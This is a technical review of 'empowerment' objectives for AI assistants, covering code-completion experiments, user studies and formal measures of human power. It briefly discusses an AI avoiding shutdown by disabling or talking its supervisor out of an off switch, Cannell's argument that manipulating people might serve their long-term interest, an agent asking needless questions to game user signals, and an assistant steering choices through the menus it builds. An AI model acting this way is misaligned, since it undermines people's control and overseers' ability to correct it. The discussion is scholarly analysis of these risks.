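This is the same as requiring the whole stretch to have a probability above $2^{-\eta}$. Ellis and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.32 in their main simulations, which corresponds to a probability of 80%, and to 4 in their study with people, which corresponds to 6%.

Suppose a programmer has a list called `prices` and has typed `for price in`. They then type `prices:` and, on the next line, `if price > 20`. With made-up probabilities, the surprisal adds up as follows.

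| Next token | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Running total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `prices` | 97% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| `:` | 99% | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| line break | 98% | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| `if` | 35% | 1.51 | 1.60 |
| `price` | 90% | 0.15 | 1.75 |
| `>` | 50% | 1.00 | 2.75 |
| `20` | 10% | 3.32 | 6.08 |

With a threshold of 0.32, the stretch ends before `if`, and the programmer decides what to do with each price. With a threshold of 4, it ends before `20`, so the assistant learns to write the check for prices above some limit and leaves the programmer to choose only the number.

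The surprisal adds up across tokens, so long stretches reach the threshold even if they contain no real decision. If the model gives every token a probability of 99%, a threshold of 0.32 allows only 22 tokens.

Ordinary fine-tuning then teaches the assistant to produce the selected stretch and stop. The threshold is used only to prepare the training data. Training does not directly reward the person's influence, so the link to empowerment depends on the argument for the rule.

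### From predictable text to low empowerment

The argument starts from the effective empowerment of the person's next token. If $X^+$ is the later text, then

$$I(Y_1; X^+ \mid x) = H(Y_1 \mid x) - H(Y_1 \mid X^+, x) \le H(Y_1 \mid x) \approx -\log_2 \hat{\pi}(y_1 \mid x)$$

The inequality always holds, because the term it drops can't be negative. A person whose next token is easy to predict therefore has little effective empowerment at that moment, and loses little if the assistant writes the token. Over several tokens, the surprisals add up.

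The last step needs more assumptions. It replaces the person's entropy, an average over everything they might have typed, with the surprisal of the one token they did type. It also assumes the language model predicts the person well. If it predicts badly, the average surprisal is higher than the entropy, so the bound still holds on average.

"Approximate upper bound" is a fair description of the average, but the bound can fail for a particular suggestion. Suppose a programmer writes `<` nine times out of ten and `<=` otherwise. The choice has an entropy of 0.47 bits, but when they write `<`, the surprisal is only 0.15 bits. With a threshold of 0.32, the training text would then continue past this choice. The rule selects stretches with low surprisal, so it tends to pick samples that understate the entropy.

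The dropped term, $H(Y_1 \mid X^+, x)$, is the uncertainty about the token that remains once the later state is known. If the later state is the full text and the token is still there, this term is zero and the bound is exact. Effective empowerment then measures only how unpredictable the typing is.

The term matters if the later state is defined as the program's behavior. Suppose a programmer is equally likely to call a variable `total` or `result`, and equally likely to write `<` or `<=` in a test where the difference changes the output. Each choice has an entropy of 1 bit, so the rule treats them alike, but the name conveys 0 bits about the program's output and the comparison conveys 1 bit. High surprisal can therefore indicate a matter of taste as well as a design decision.

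Predictable text can also be important. Most programmers leave a security check switched on, so a model can predict that line with confidence, even though switching the check off would change what the program does. Because programmers rarely use the option to switch it off, that option adds capacity but almost no effective empowerment. If the assistant writes the line, the programmer can still reject it but may never think about switching the check off.

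The derivation also covers only one moment, because Ellis and colleagues set the discount factor $\gamma$ to zero, which drops the person's later influence from the original objective. They argue that an assistant that writes the routine parts brings the programmer to the next decision sooner. This is plausible, but the inequality shows only that the programmer gives up little influence now, not that they gain influence later.

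### Simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower with language models in place of people. The training data were 4,138 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, each with one solution, correct or not, by the model Gemma-3-27B-it. The untrained assistant estimated the likelihoods from the code alone, without seeing the problem, so the programmer's goal was unknown to it, as a person's would be.

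The test used 554 problems from LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated collection of contest problems. In each round, the assistant made a suggestion, and the simulated programmer accepted or rejected it and then added up to ten tokens. A problem counted as solved if the program passed every test case after at most 50 rounds. Ellis and colleagues ran the experiment with Gemma as the programmer, and again with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as both the programmer and the source of the training data. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. "Fixed length" means an assistant fine-tuned to write the next 20 tokens, wherever they end.

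| Programmer | Assistant | Empower | Fixed length | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Gemma | Qwen3-8B | 17.8 | 8.6 | 9.2 |
| Gemma | Qwen3-14B | 17.0 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2 | 9.7 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8 | 16.7 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9 | 14.5 | 16.1 |

Empower solved the most problems in every row. The preprint's abstract gives an average gain of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, but these figures give averages of 117% with Gemma and 98% with Llama, and the largest single gain is 191%. When Llama was the programmer, fixed-length training also made the assistants worse than untrained ones, so Empower's gain looks larger when measured against it. For Qwen3-8B, an untrained version limited to ten tokens reached 19.8% and Empower reached 21.8%, a difference about the size of the standard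 error.

Another score, the discounted pass rate, also counts the programmer's effort:

$$\text{DPR} = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] \cdot 0.999^{\,0.1 \cdot \text{tokens read} \,+\, 0.5 \cdot \text{tokens written}}$$

A correct program that required reading 1,000 tokens and writing 200 scores 0.82. Empower also had the highest results on this score. But with Llama as the programmer, the ten-token versions had higher acceptance rates than Empower for all three assistants, though they solved fewer problems.

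Caution is more useful in the simulation than in a real code editor because the simulated programmer could not change earlier code, so a bad suggestion, once accepted, stayed in the program. The same model also generated both the training data and the simulated programmer's code, which makes that programmer's next tokens easier to predict than an unfamiliar programmer's.

### The study with 18 people

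In the study with people, Ellis and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained with Empower to the untrained model, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. A pilot study had favoured these two versions. Each participant worked on one of two Python problems, one about a player crossing a grid with lava squares and the other about a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. Participants worked alone for up to 25 minutes, then with each assistant for up to 15 minutes, in random order. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which assistant was which.

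| Measure | Empower | Untrained, 20 tokens | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would enjoy using more | 78% | 22% | 0.015 |
| More relevant suggestions | 61% | 39% | 0.240 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% | 0.0002 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 | 0.0118 |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 | – |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 | – |

The preference for Empower corresponds to 14 of 18 people. The p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test; a two-sided test gives 0.03. The 95% confidence interval for the share who prefer Empower runs from about 52% to 94%, so the direction of the preference is fairly clear but its size is uncertain.

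Empower's acceptance rate was 31% higher than the other assistant's in relative terms, or 1.9 percentage points. Participants still accepted fewer suggestions from Empower, about 17 each compared with 21, because it made fewer. They deleted 26% fewer characters per accepted suggestion from Empower, but its suggestions were 47% shorter. If the accepted suggestions were of average length, participants deleted about 22% of Empower's text and 16% of the other assistant's. The drop in deletions may therefore be due only to the shorter suggestions.

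The version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 has a more restrained abstract. It keeps the 78% preference and the 31% higher acceptance rate, but omits the 192% gain, the simulated environment and the 38% reduction in suggestions. It also no longer describes the method as a framework for aligned agents "at scale". The lay summary calls the results the first demonstration, to the team's knowledge, that training can make an AI assistant empower the person it works with in a real setting.

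### Empowerment or caution

Neither study measured empowerment. Ellis and colleagues recorded solved problems, effort, acceptance, deletions and preferences, all of which could improve simply because the assistant stopped when it was unsure. *Deep Learning-based Code Completion* (2025) reports that when models had more than 90% confidence in a completion, it was usually correct in more than 70% of cases. An assistant that suggests only likely text will therefore make fewer mistakes, whether or not the person gains influence.

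Other developers have arrived at similar behaviour without using the concept of empowerment. Cursor, a code editor, trained its completion model on users' decisions to accept or reject suggestions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a simplified version in which the model receives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for making no suggestion. The expected reward for a suggestion is therefore positive only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, much the same pattern as Empower's.

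Acceptance is a doubtful measure. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, focusing too much on it can favour many short, simple suggestions, so the company also tracks how many accepted characters stay in the code.

The closest alternative comes from Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Guessing to Placeholding*, at the Chinese company Tencent. Their assistant leaves a blank where it is unsure and carries on after it. They derive the rule from the cost of editing. If $C_{\text{wrong}}$ is the cost of correcting a wrong guess and $C_{\text{blank}}$ the cost of filling a blank, a blank is better when the model's confidence in its best guess satisfies

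$$P_{\max} < 1 - \frac{C_{\text{blank}}}{C_{\text{wrong}}}$$

If correcting a mistake takes four seconds and filling in a blank takes one, the assistant should leave a blank whenever its confidence is below 75%. In a comparison of 1.8 million real interactions, the version with blanks reduced reading and editing time by 31% and keystrokes and edits by 37%, with slightly longer suggestions. This supports the claim that leaving uncertain details to programmers saves effort, and it is far stronger evidence than a study of 18 people. The theory behind the method has no term for the programmers' influence.

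In *R-U-SURE?*, Johnson, Tarlow and Walder (2023) had pursued the same goal with a different method. They sampled many programs the user might have in mind and marked the parts of a suggestion that would be useful for only some of them. Their method identified uncertain regions more accurately than token probabilities did.

Likelihood is also an imperfect signal of where a decision is needed. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) measured how well models predict code in 881 GitHub projects and found Java easy to predict and Shell scripts hard. A single threshold would therefore interrupt a Shell programmer more often than a Java programmer with the same number of decisions to make. Models can also be confidently wrong. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found that two models on one benchmark were more confident in the least certain tokens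 of their incorrect programs than in those of their correct ones. Zhu and colleagues found that applying a fixed threshold to the output of untrained models brought no net benefit, because badly placed blanks cancelled out the useful ones. Empower avoids part of this problem because it uses its threshold to select training text, and the model learns where to stop.

The evidence so far supports having an assistant stop when it is uncertain about the next token. To support empowerment in particular, an experiment would have to use cases where a token's influence doesn't match its uncertainty, such as variable names that are hard to predict but don't affect what the program does, and security settings that are easy to predict but do. Researchers could change each token, run the resulting programs and measure how much their behaviour changes. If programmers did better with an assistant that stopped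 at influential tokens than with one that stopped at unlikely ones, that would be evidence that influence matters beyond uncertainty.

### Agents that finish whole tasks

Ellis and colleagues suggest that an agent could likewise take the actions a person would predictably take and leave the rest to that person. Their experiments covered only short completions on contest problems, and the rule doesn't extend easily to longer work. A program of 1,000 tokens, each 99% probable, has a total surprisal of 14.5 bits, far above either of their thresholds. Raising the threshold to 15 bits would allow this routine program, but also a short one containing 14 design decisions, each between two equally likely options.

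The rule also scores exact wording, so two functions that do the same thing but are written differently count as different continuations. As the task grows, the probability of any single version falls. An agent would instead need to estimate whether the person would accept the result, which is closer to guessing the person's goals, something empowerment was supposed to avoid.

In the study, participants typed between suggestions that averaged 44 characters, so they knew the surrounding code. An agent may instead return thousands of lines. Willison (2026) reports Geoffrey Litt's argument that programmers need to understand what an agent has built to take part in the next step. A programmer who doesn't understand it can still type any token, but has little idea what it will do. *Scaling Collaborative Effort with Agents* (2026), which used case studies and simulations, reports that agents built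 to finish tasks alone often perform poorly over several rounds of work with people.

Coding agents already stop on their own. TechRadar, reporting on Anthropic's research, writes that Claude pauses to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and asks about twice as many questions on complex tasks as on simple ones. According to a summary by the software company Darwin AI, Claude most often stops to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). The person then usually picks from the agent's list instead of typing the next piece of code.

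An agent can also learn to stop when no decision is needed. According to a summary on daily.dev, Cursor trained its agent Composer on signals from real users, and the agent began to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Such questions would increase any count of the decisions left to programmers without giving them more control.

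## Whether more empowerment helps people reach their goals

An assistant that raises people's empowerment without asking what they want relies on the assumption that more control over the future helps people reach their goals, whatever those are. An informal argument and a theorem both support this assumption, but their conditions often fail in everyday decisions. A newer alternative measures how likely people are to attain their goals. It needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people behave.

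### Long-term goals and open options

In 2022 Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI safety, argued that an AI system doesn't need a detailed model of human values, because it can empower people instead. The argument starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals require the same intermediate steps. Someone who hopes to sail around the world in thirty years and someone who hopes to found a school should both stay healthy and save money. The more distant the goals, the longer the two plans coincide. Cannell concludes that empowerment approximates almost any goal of a patient enough person.

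Cannell also argues that the approach is feasible, because a capable AI system will need to estimate its own empowerment to plan well and could estimate people's empowerment in the same way. If the calculation were impossible, systems that seek power for themselves would be impossible too.

The argument's weakness is that different plans coincide only in their early stages. The sailor eventually has to spend the savings on a boat, and the founder on a building. An assistant that maximises options has no reason to help with either purchase, because unspent savings could still buy a boat or a building.

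Cannell accepts that empowerment is a poor guide to short-term wants, which can matter a great deal. If a person gives each year 3% less weight than the year before, the first 20 years get 46% of the total weight. At 10% a year, they get 88%. Cannell suggests using a learned model for short-term wants, since they are the easiest to learn, and empowerment for the distant future. The assistant would then still have all the problems of reward inference when dealing with the near future.

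Altruism is another difficulty, since a parent may gladly sacrifice options by giving their savings to a child. Cannell suggests empowering every agent the system can detect, which requires some way of weighing people against each other.

Cannell sees changing values as a point in favour of empowerment, because the values that differ most from empowerment are also the most likely to change over a long life. A system that locked in today's values could therefore do lasting harm. But an assistant might change people's values itself. Cannell expects that a system might one day alter people's minds if their minds became the main limit on their empowerment, and argues that this would probably be in their long-term interest, though people who want to keep the minds they have would disagree.

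Safety measures that only remove actions, such as a fence at the top of a staircase, can't raise a person's exact channel capacity over any horizon. Capacity is a maximum over all ways of acting, including those that avoid a fall, and without the fence the person can still do everything they could do with it. A defender of empowerment can answer that the fence raises empowerment in the long run, because a fall may kill or disable someone and so remove far more options. This answer works only if the calculation includes the chance that the person will stumble, and that takes a model of how the person behaves.

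### Whose wants are they?

Steven Byrnes objects in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that the everyday idea of empowerment rests on a confused picture of human agency. People's goals are partly undecided, and a conversation can change them. An AI system could prevent its shutdown by disabling the off switch, or by persuading its supervisor not to press it. Most people would say the supervisor loses power either way, but a supervisor who has been persuaded is doing exactly what they want.

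According to Byrnes, people intuitively treat a person's will as having no causes of its own. On this view, someone is manipulated when the causes of their action lead back to someone else's will. If Bob lies about what a button does and another person presses it, the press is really Bob's doing. But every desire has causes, including biology and circumstances. The better an AI system can predict how people will respond to its words, the less the distinction between advice and manipulation matches anything in its model of the world.

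Byrnes considers several ways to define the distinction and finds none that would help. A rule against changing what people want would also rule out telling them true facts, because facts change their wants. A system indifferent to what people ended up believing would be bad at explaining anything new. Some readers of the essay point out that many cases are clear and that people can judge for themselves which kinds of influence they accept. Byrnes worries that an AI system could gradually shift those judgements too.

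Channel capacity is defined without reference to what a person wants, which avoids the confusion about free will but also means it can't be used to detect manipulation. A supervisor with a reliable off switch has 1 bit of capacity whether or not a system has talked them out of using it. In a comment on Byrnes's essay, Cannell agreed that empowerment "is not the absence of being manipulated". Cannell wrote that manipulating people might sometimes be the best way to increase their long-term potential, and that any approach to alignment will face this tradeoff, as parents do with their children.

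### A theorem about average reward

Myers and colleagues, in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, prove what they believe is the first formal link between maximising empowerment and maximising reward. They assume that the person chooses better actions more often than worse ones, with a rationality coefficient $\beta$, as in the usual model for reward inference. The person's reward function is drawn at random from a range of possibilities. If $\mathcal{E}$ is effective empowerment added up over time, and $\mathcal{J}$ is the person's average reward on a scale from 0 to 1, then

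$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathcal{J} \ge \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$$

where $e \approx 2.718$.

The proof first shows that a person's actions can't carry more information about the distant future than about their reward function, because over a long horizon, where they end up depends on what they want. It then limits how much the actions can reveal about the reward function. Someone who acts almost at random reveals very little, and they reveal more only if some actions are worth more to them than others. High effective empowerment is therefore a sign that the person's choices are bringing them reward.

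The guarantee becomes weaker as the person becomes more rational. Suppose effective empowerment is 0.25 nats, or 0.36 bits. The theorem then guarantees an average reward of at least 0.68 with $\beta = 2$, 0.34 with $\beta = 4$, and only 0.07 with $\beta = 20$. More rational people probably do better despite the weaker guarantee. Their effective empowerment may also be higher, which would offset some of the loss, but in a finite world it has a ceiling, while $1/\beta$ approaches zero as $\beta$ grows.

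A higher guaranteed minimum also doesn't imply a higher reward. With $\beta = 2$, an assistant that raised effective empowerment from 0.04 to 0.09 nats would raise the minimum from 0.27 to 0.41, but the person's actual reward could still drop from 0.8 to 0.5 without contradicting the theorem. Because the minimum grows with the square root of effective empowerment, doubling the minimum takes four times as much effective empowerment.

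The theorem assumes that rewards are spread evenly over all states, so a person is as likely to care about one state as any other. Human goals are much coarser. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues put it, people care whether a room is clean, not where each dust particle lies. Myers and colleagues note that other distributions would need a correction that favours the states people are more likely to want. To apply it, a designer would still have to estimate what people want.

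The theorem also assumes that the person can eventually reach every state from every other, which excludes death and any other irreversible change.

Finally, the discount factor $\gamma$ must be close enough to 1, which corresponds to a long horizon. The coding method Empower sets it to zero, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Looking ahead also matters in practice. When Myers and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise only the person's immediate influence, it did far worse than their usual version with $\gamma = 0.9$.

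### Choices that close options

Some of life's most important choices reduce a person's options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer places to go on holiday. Few people would want an assistant to discourage them from having children for that reason. A recovering alcoholic who empties the drinks cabinet also gives up an option on purpose. AvE's tunnel raises the same problem, because the person can reach the goal only by giving up other destinations.

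Whether an assistant would interfere depends on when it measures empowerment. Suppose a couple can have a child, which leaves 4 later outcomes open, or remain childless, which leaves 16. Today they can reach all 20 outcomes, so their empowerment is 4.32 bits. An assistant that maximised only today's empowerment would not interfere, because making it impossible for them to have a child would reduce their empowerment to 4 bits.

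The result changes if the assistant adds up empowerment over time.

| | Today (bits) | After the choice (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The couple is free to choose and has a child | 4.32 | 2.00 | 6.32 |
| The assistant prevents it | 4.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 |

An assistant that expected the couple to choose to have a child would now have a reason to prevent it. ESR also adds up influence over time, although it counts effective empowerment instead of capacity. A designer can't simply drop the adding up over time, because it also lets an assistant accept small losses for later gains.

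The figures also depend on how finely the model describes states. A model that distinguished all the things parents can do with a child might give them more than 16 outcomes, which could change whether parenthood appears to raise or lower empowerment.

### Measuring the chance of attaining goals

Heitzig and Potham start with a list of goals the person might have. For each one, they ask how likely the person would be to attain it if they pursued it. A goal $g$ is a set of states in which the person has what they want. The goal attainment capability of person $h$ in state $s$ is

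$$C_h^g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g \\ 0 & \text{if the process has ended outside } g \\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\left[C_h^g(s')\right] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and the average assumes that the person is pursuing $g$. The factor $\gamma_h$, between 0 and 1, discounts for delay. With $\gamma_h = 0.95$, a 90% chance of reaching the goal in exactly three steps gives a capability of $0.9 \times 0.95^3 \approx 0.77$.

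Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from six axioms. Capability may depend only on the probabilities of different courses of events. It must be 0 exactly when the goal is out of reach, 1 once the person has attained it, and less than 1 before that. Its current value must depend only on its possible values at the next step and must rise smoothly with them. When two situations share a possible next state, capability in that state must not affect which situation ranks higher. These axioms allow a family of formulas, and Heitzig and Potham call their choice of the simplest one pragmatic.

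Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals on the list:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

The exponent $\zeta$ (zeta) is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. If a person can attain any of $k$ goals immediately and for certain, and no others, their individual power is $\log_2 k$ bits, the same as the empowerment of someone who can reach $k$ states.

Seven more axioms lead to this formula:

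- The names of the goals don't matter, only how attainable they are.
- Individual power rises continuously when any goal becomes more attainable.
- A goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which one ranks higher.
- Adding an unreachable goal to the list changes nothing.
- Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
- Delaying all goals equally doesn't change the ranking of situations.
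- If a person faces two unrelated situations at once, their power in each adds up.

The unreliable stop button shows how the measure differs from capacity. "Continue" always works and "stop" works 80% of the time, so with $\zeta = 2$ the supervisor's individual power is $\log_2(1^2 + 0.8^2) = 0.71$ bits, compared with a capacity of 0.62 bits. If the supervisor is tired and presses "stop" only half the times they want to, their capability for stopping the machine falls to 0.4 and their individual power to 0.21 bits, but the capacity remains 0.62 bits.

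### The preference for reliability

The axiom about shifting capability is a value judgement. Suppose one person has an even chance of attaining each of four goals, and another can always attain two of them but never the other two. If each person is equally likely to want any of the four goals, both get what they want half the time. With $\zeta = 2$, however, the first has 0 bits of individual power and the second has 1 bit. Someone who wants one of the excluded goals would disagree with that ranking.

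The same preference affects how many options an assistant would offer. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who chooses from a menu where each option fulfils a different goal, and who makes more mistakes as the menu gets longer. The assistant's best menu size is about $(e^{\beta_h} - 1)/(\zeta - 1)$, where $\beta_h$ is the person's rationality coefficient. With $\beta_h = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, the best menu has about 19 options.

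| Options on the menu | Chance of picking the one they want | Individual power (bits) | Capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 | 2.32 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 | 4.25 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 | 6.64 |

An assistant that maximised capacity would offer all 100 options, which can serve a person better than a shorter menu. If they are equally likely to want any of the 100, they get what they want 17% of the time with the full menu but only 10% of the time with 19 options, because what they want usually isn't among the 19. Individual power is higher for the shorter menu because its formula gives extra weight to reliability. If $\zeta$ were 1, individual power would also keep rising as the menu grew. A designer therefore has to decide how much reliability is worth.

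The case for modelling mistakes is stronger when an assistant can ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives or confirms the wrong command 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces the value by 1%. If the assistant obeys at once, the person's capability for getting what they want is 0.89. If it asks for confirmation once, this rises to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly by adding delay and another chance of a mistake. Heitzig and Potham point out that an assistant that maximises channel capacity has no reason to ask.

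### From individual power to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect the two measures through a third, goal revelation, which is the mutual information between a person's goal $G$ and the course of events $\xi$ that follows. It measures how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching what happens. With four equally likely goals, it is at most 2 bits. It is zero if the person acts the same way whatever they want.

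Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that

$$B(s) \;\le\; I(G;\, \xi \mid s) \;\le\; I(A_h \to \xi \mid s) \;\le\; \mathcal{E}_h(s)$$

From left to right, the terms are a minimum calculated from individual power; goal revelation; the directed information from the person's actions to what follows; and empowerment. Empowerment here is the closed-loop version, which counts every state along the way.

The inequality on the right holds because empowerment is a maximum over all ways of behaving, including the way the person actually behaves.

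The middle inequality holds because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, so outcomes can't carry more information about the goal than about the actions. The difference between the two is the influence of choices unrelated to the goal, such as a whim or a random experiment. It is zero for someone who always pursues a given goal in the same way.

For the inequality on the left, imagine an observer who sees which goal the events fulfilled and guesses that this was the one the person wanted. If people usually attain their goals, the guess is usually right. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts the error rate of such guesses into a minimum amount of information. With $N$ equally likely goals,

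$$B = \log_2 N - h(x) - x\log_2(N-1), \qquad x = 1 - \frac{2^{I_h}}{N}$$

where $x$ is an upper limit on the error rate and $h(x)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $x$. If the observer might do no better than random guessing, $B$ is zero. The formula requires that no course of events fulfils two goals and that none of the goals is already fulfilled at the start. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also allow $\zeta = 1$, which makes the arithmetic easier. If a person can attain each of four goals 90% of the time, then $x$ is 0.1 and $B$ is 1.37 bits, so their empowerment must be at least 1.37 bits as well.

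Empowerment is therefore necessary for attaining many different goals. A person with only 1 bit of empowerment and four equally likely goals can't attain their goal more than about 81% of the time. If that 1 bit comes from a single accept-or-reject decision, they succeed at most half the time, because the two outcomes can fulfil at most two of the four goals.

However, empowerment isn't enough for people to reach their goals. A person with $N$ possible goals who pursues each in a fixed way uses at most $\log_2 N$ bits, and an assistant can keep adding capacity that they have no use for. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that empowerment can be high when revelation is zero, as with the board of useless switches. They also prove that high revelation can lead to no attainment at all, if an interface turns every request into the wrong result.

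### How far the measures agree

To compare the measures in less contrived situations, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 environments with 50 states each and randomly drawn probabilities. In every state, a simulated person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, each of which was also a possible goal. The person always took the action most likely to achieve their goal.

Across the 50,000 states, empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the minimum $B$ 0.274 bits. Individual power averaged 1.228 bits, which corresponds to reaching the goal about 47% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Goal revelation was far below its maximum of 2.32 bits, mainly because the outcomes were so random. It was also limited because two goals called for the same action in a third of the states, which made them indistinguishable.

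The state with the most empowerment was also the state with the most goal revelation in 57.8% of environments. With 50 states, random picks would agree only 2% of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' comparison to a coin flip understates the agreement. In many of the environments where the two states differed, the state with the most revelation still had nearly the most empowerment. On average, the state with the most revelation had more empowerment than about 98% of the states in its environment. The state with the highest $B$ had the most revelation in 41.8% of environments.

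Empowerment was a fairly good guide to goal revelation in these simulations, but the conditions were favourable. Every outcome was something the person might want, so there were no useless switches to inflate the capacity. Most real environments have many states that nobody cares about. The rank correlation between empowerment and revelation also fell as the numbers of actions and goals grew, from 0.86 with four actions and three goals to 0.70 with twelve actions and eight goals.

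### An estimate from logs

Individual power depends on what would happen if the person pursued goals they may not have, so a log of their behaviour can't show it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive another minimum for goal revelation, which needs only two averages from recorded sessions. $P$ is the share of sessions that fulfilled the goal the person was pursuing, and $K$ is the average number of goals on the list that a session fulfilled, intended or not. With $N$ equally likely goals,

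$$I(G;\, \xi \mid s) \ge P\log_2\frac{P}{K/N} + (1-P)\log_2\frac{1-P}{1-K/N}$$

$K/N$ is the probability that a session would fulfil a goal picked at random from the list. If sessions fulfil people's own goals no more often than that, what people want makes no visible difference to their success, and the minimum is zero. Unlike $B$, this formula also works when one session can fulfil several goals.

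Suppose a travel assistant's developers list ten things users might want, such as a short journey or a quiet hotel. Users get what they are after in 80% of sessions, and the average session fulfils two of the ten goals. Then $K/N$ is 0.2, and the minimum is

$$0.8\log_2\frac{0.8}{0.2} + 0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.8} = 1.6 - 0.4 = 1.2 \text{ bits}$$

out of a possible 3.32.

| Users who get what they want | Goals fulfilled per session | Chance level | Minimum revelation (bits) |
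|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 20% | 1.20 |
| 50% | 2 | 20% | 0.32 |
| 0% | 2 | 20% | 0.32 |
| 80% | 8 | 80% | 0.00 |

The table shows why the result should be reported with the success rate. Users who succeed half the time and users who never succeed both produce 0.32 bits, because consistently missing a goal also gives information about what the goal was. The figure is a good sign only if the success rate is above chance. In the last row, users are often satisfied, but the assistant delivers much the same thing whatever they ask for.

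The calculation needs labels for what each user wanted and which goals each session fulfilled. These labels may be hard to obtain and may be wrong. Users may also stop asking for things the assistant never delivers, which would raise the success rate of the remaining sessions even though the users had lost something. The formula assumes that all goals are equally common, so a developer would have to check whether some had disappeared from the logs.

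Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose using this measure to monitor how much power users of a deployed system retain. They advise against training a system to increase it, because a system rewarded according to its own measurement will make that measurement unreliable.

### Choosing the goals and modelling the person

The designer has to decide which goals to list, and the names-don't-matter axiom makes every goal count equally. If the designer lists 20 holiday destinations and one goal called "good health", an assistant that secures all the destinations gives the person 4.32 bits, while one that secures only their health gives them 0 bits. Dividing health into 20 separate goals would remove the difference. Channel capacity has the same problem because it depends on how the designer describes states, but a list of goals at least makes the designer's choice visible.

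Heitzig and Potham require the list to cover every state, so that whatever happens fulfils at least one goal. They suggest deriving the list from what large language models have learned about people's goals in general, which would avoid collecting data about individuals. Goals missing from the list don't count. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also did not consider goals outside the list.

The model of the person can also be wrong. In the stop button example, modelling the supervisor as alert would give 0.71 bits when the true figure was 0.21. Heitzig and Potham warn that errors in choosing goals or training the world model could lead to "wishful thinking", in which a convenient but inaccurate model overstates people's power. Reward inference uses a similar model of behaviour to guess which goal the person has, which Heitzig and Potham's assistant never does.

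Some objections to empowerment apply to individual power too. If each later outcome counts as a goal, the couple deciding about a child has the same 4.32, 2 and 4 bits as before. Heitzig and Potham also combine power over time, giving extra weight to periods when it is low, so their assistant could have the same reason to interfere. Byrnes's objection applies as well, because individual power covers every goal on the list, whatever the person currently wants. It therefore stays the same if an assistant talks them out of one goal and into another.

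Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the assistant forms beliefs about a person's actual goals and gives the more likely ones more weight in the sum. How quickly it learned and unlearned these beliefs would determine how closely it resembled an ordinary assistant that infers goals. If the assistant strongly believed that the couple wanted a child, it would give that outcome more weight than the holidays they would give up.

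## When the AI system builds the menu

An AI assistant often draws up the options itself, as when a coding agent offers three ways to fix a bug or a travel assistant shows four flights. The person's capacity then measures their control over which option is chosen, but not who decided what was on the menu, which can matter more.

### A channel the assistant has built

The world alone determines what an animal's actions do on a grid, but when a person uses an assistant, the assistant's policy partly determines what the person's actions do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues hold that policy fixed when they calculate the person's capacity, so the policy becomes part of the channel. The result correctly describes what the person could do, given how the assistant behaves, but not why the assistant behaves that way or whether it would offer something else to a person with different wishes.

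Suppose there are 1,024 possible outcomes, sorted into 256 separate menus of four. The assistant picks a menu, which fixes $\log_2 256 = 8$ bits of the outcome, and the person picks one of the four outcomes on it, which fixes the remaining 2 bits. If they swap roles, the person fixes 8 bits and the assistant fixes 2.

If the assistant can predict the person's pick from each menu, it knows which outcome each menu will lead to, and can bring about any of 256 outcomes by choosing the right menu. The person's capacity is still 2 bits, because it includes what the other three picks would have done, even if the assistant chose the menu knowing that the person would never make them.

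An assistant that can build its own menus has even more control. To get a particular outcome chosen, it lists that outcome with three others that the person likes less. This works for every outcome except the three at the bottom of the person's ranking, so the assistant can bring about 1,021 of the 1,024. The person may end up with their 1,021st choice even though they picked freely from four options. The person's capacity is 2 bits whether or not the menu includes their favourite outcome.

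| Arrangement | Person's capacity (bits) | Assistant's capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant picks one of 256 menus, person picks from it | 2 | 8 |
| Person picks one of 256 menus, assistant picks from it | 8 | 2 |
| Assistant writes any menu of four and can predict the pick | 2 | just under 10 |
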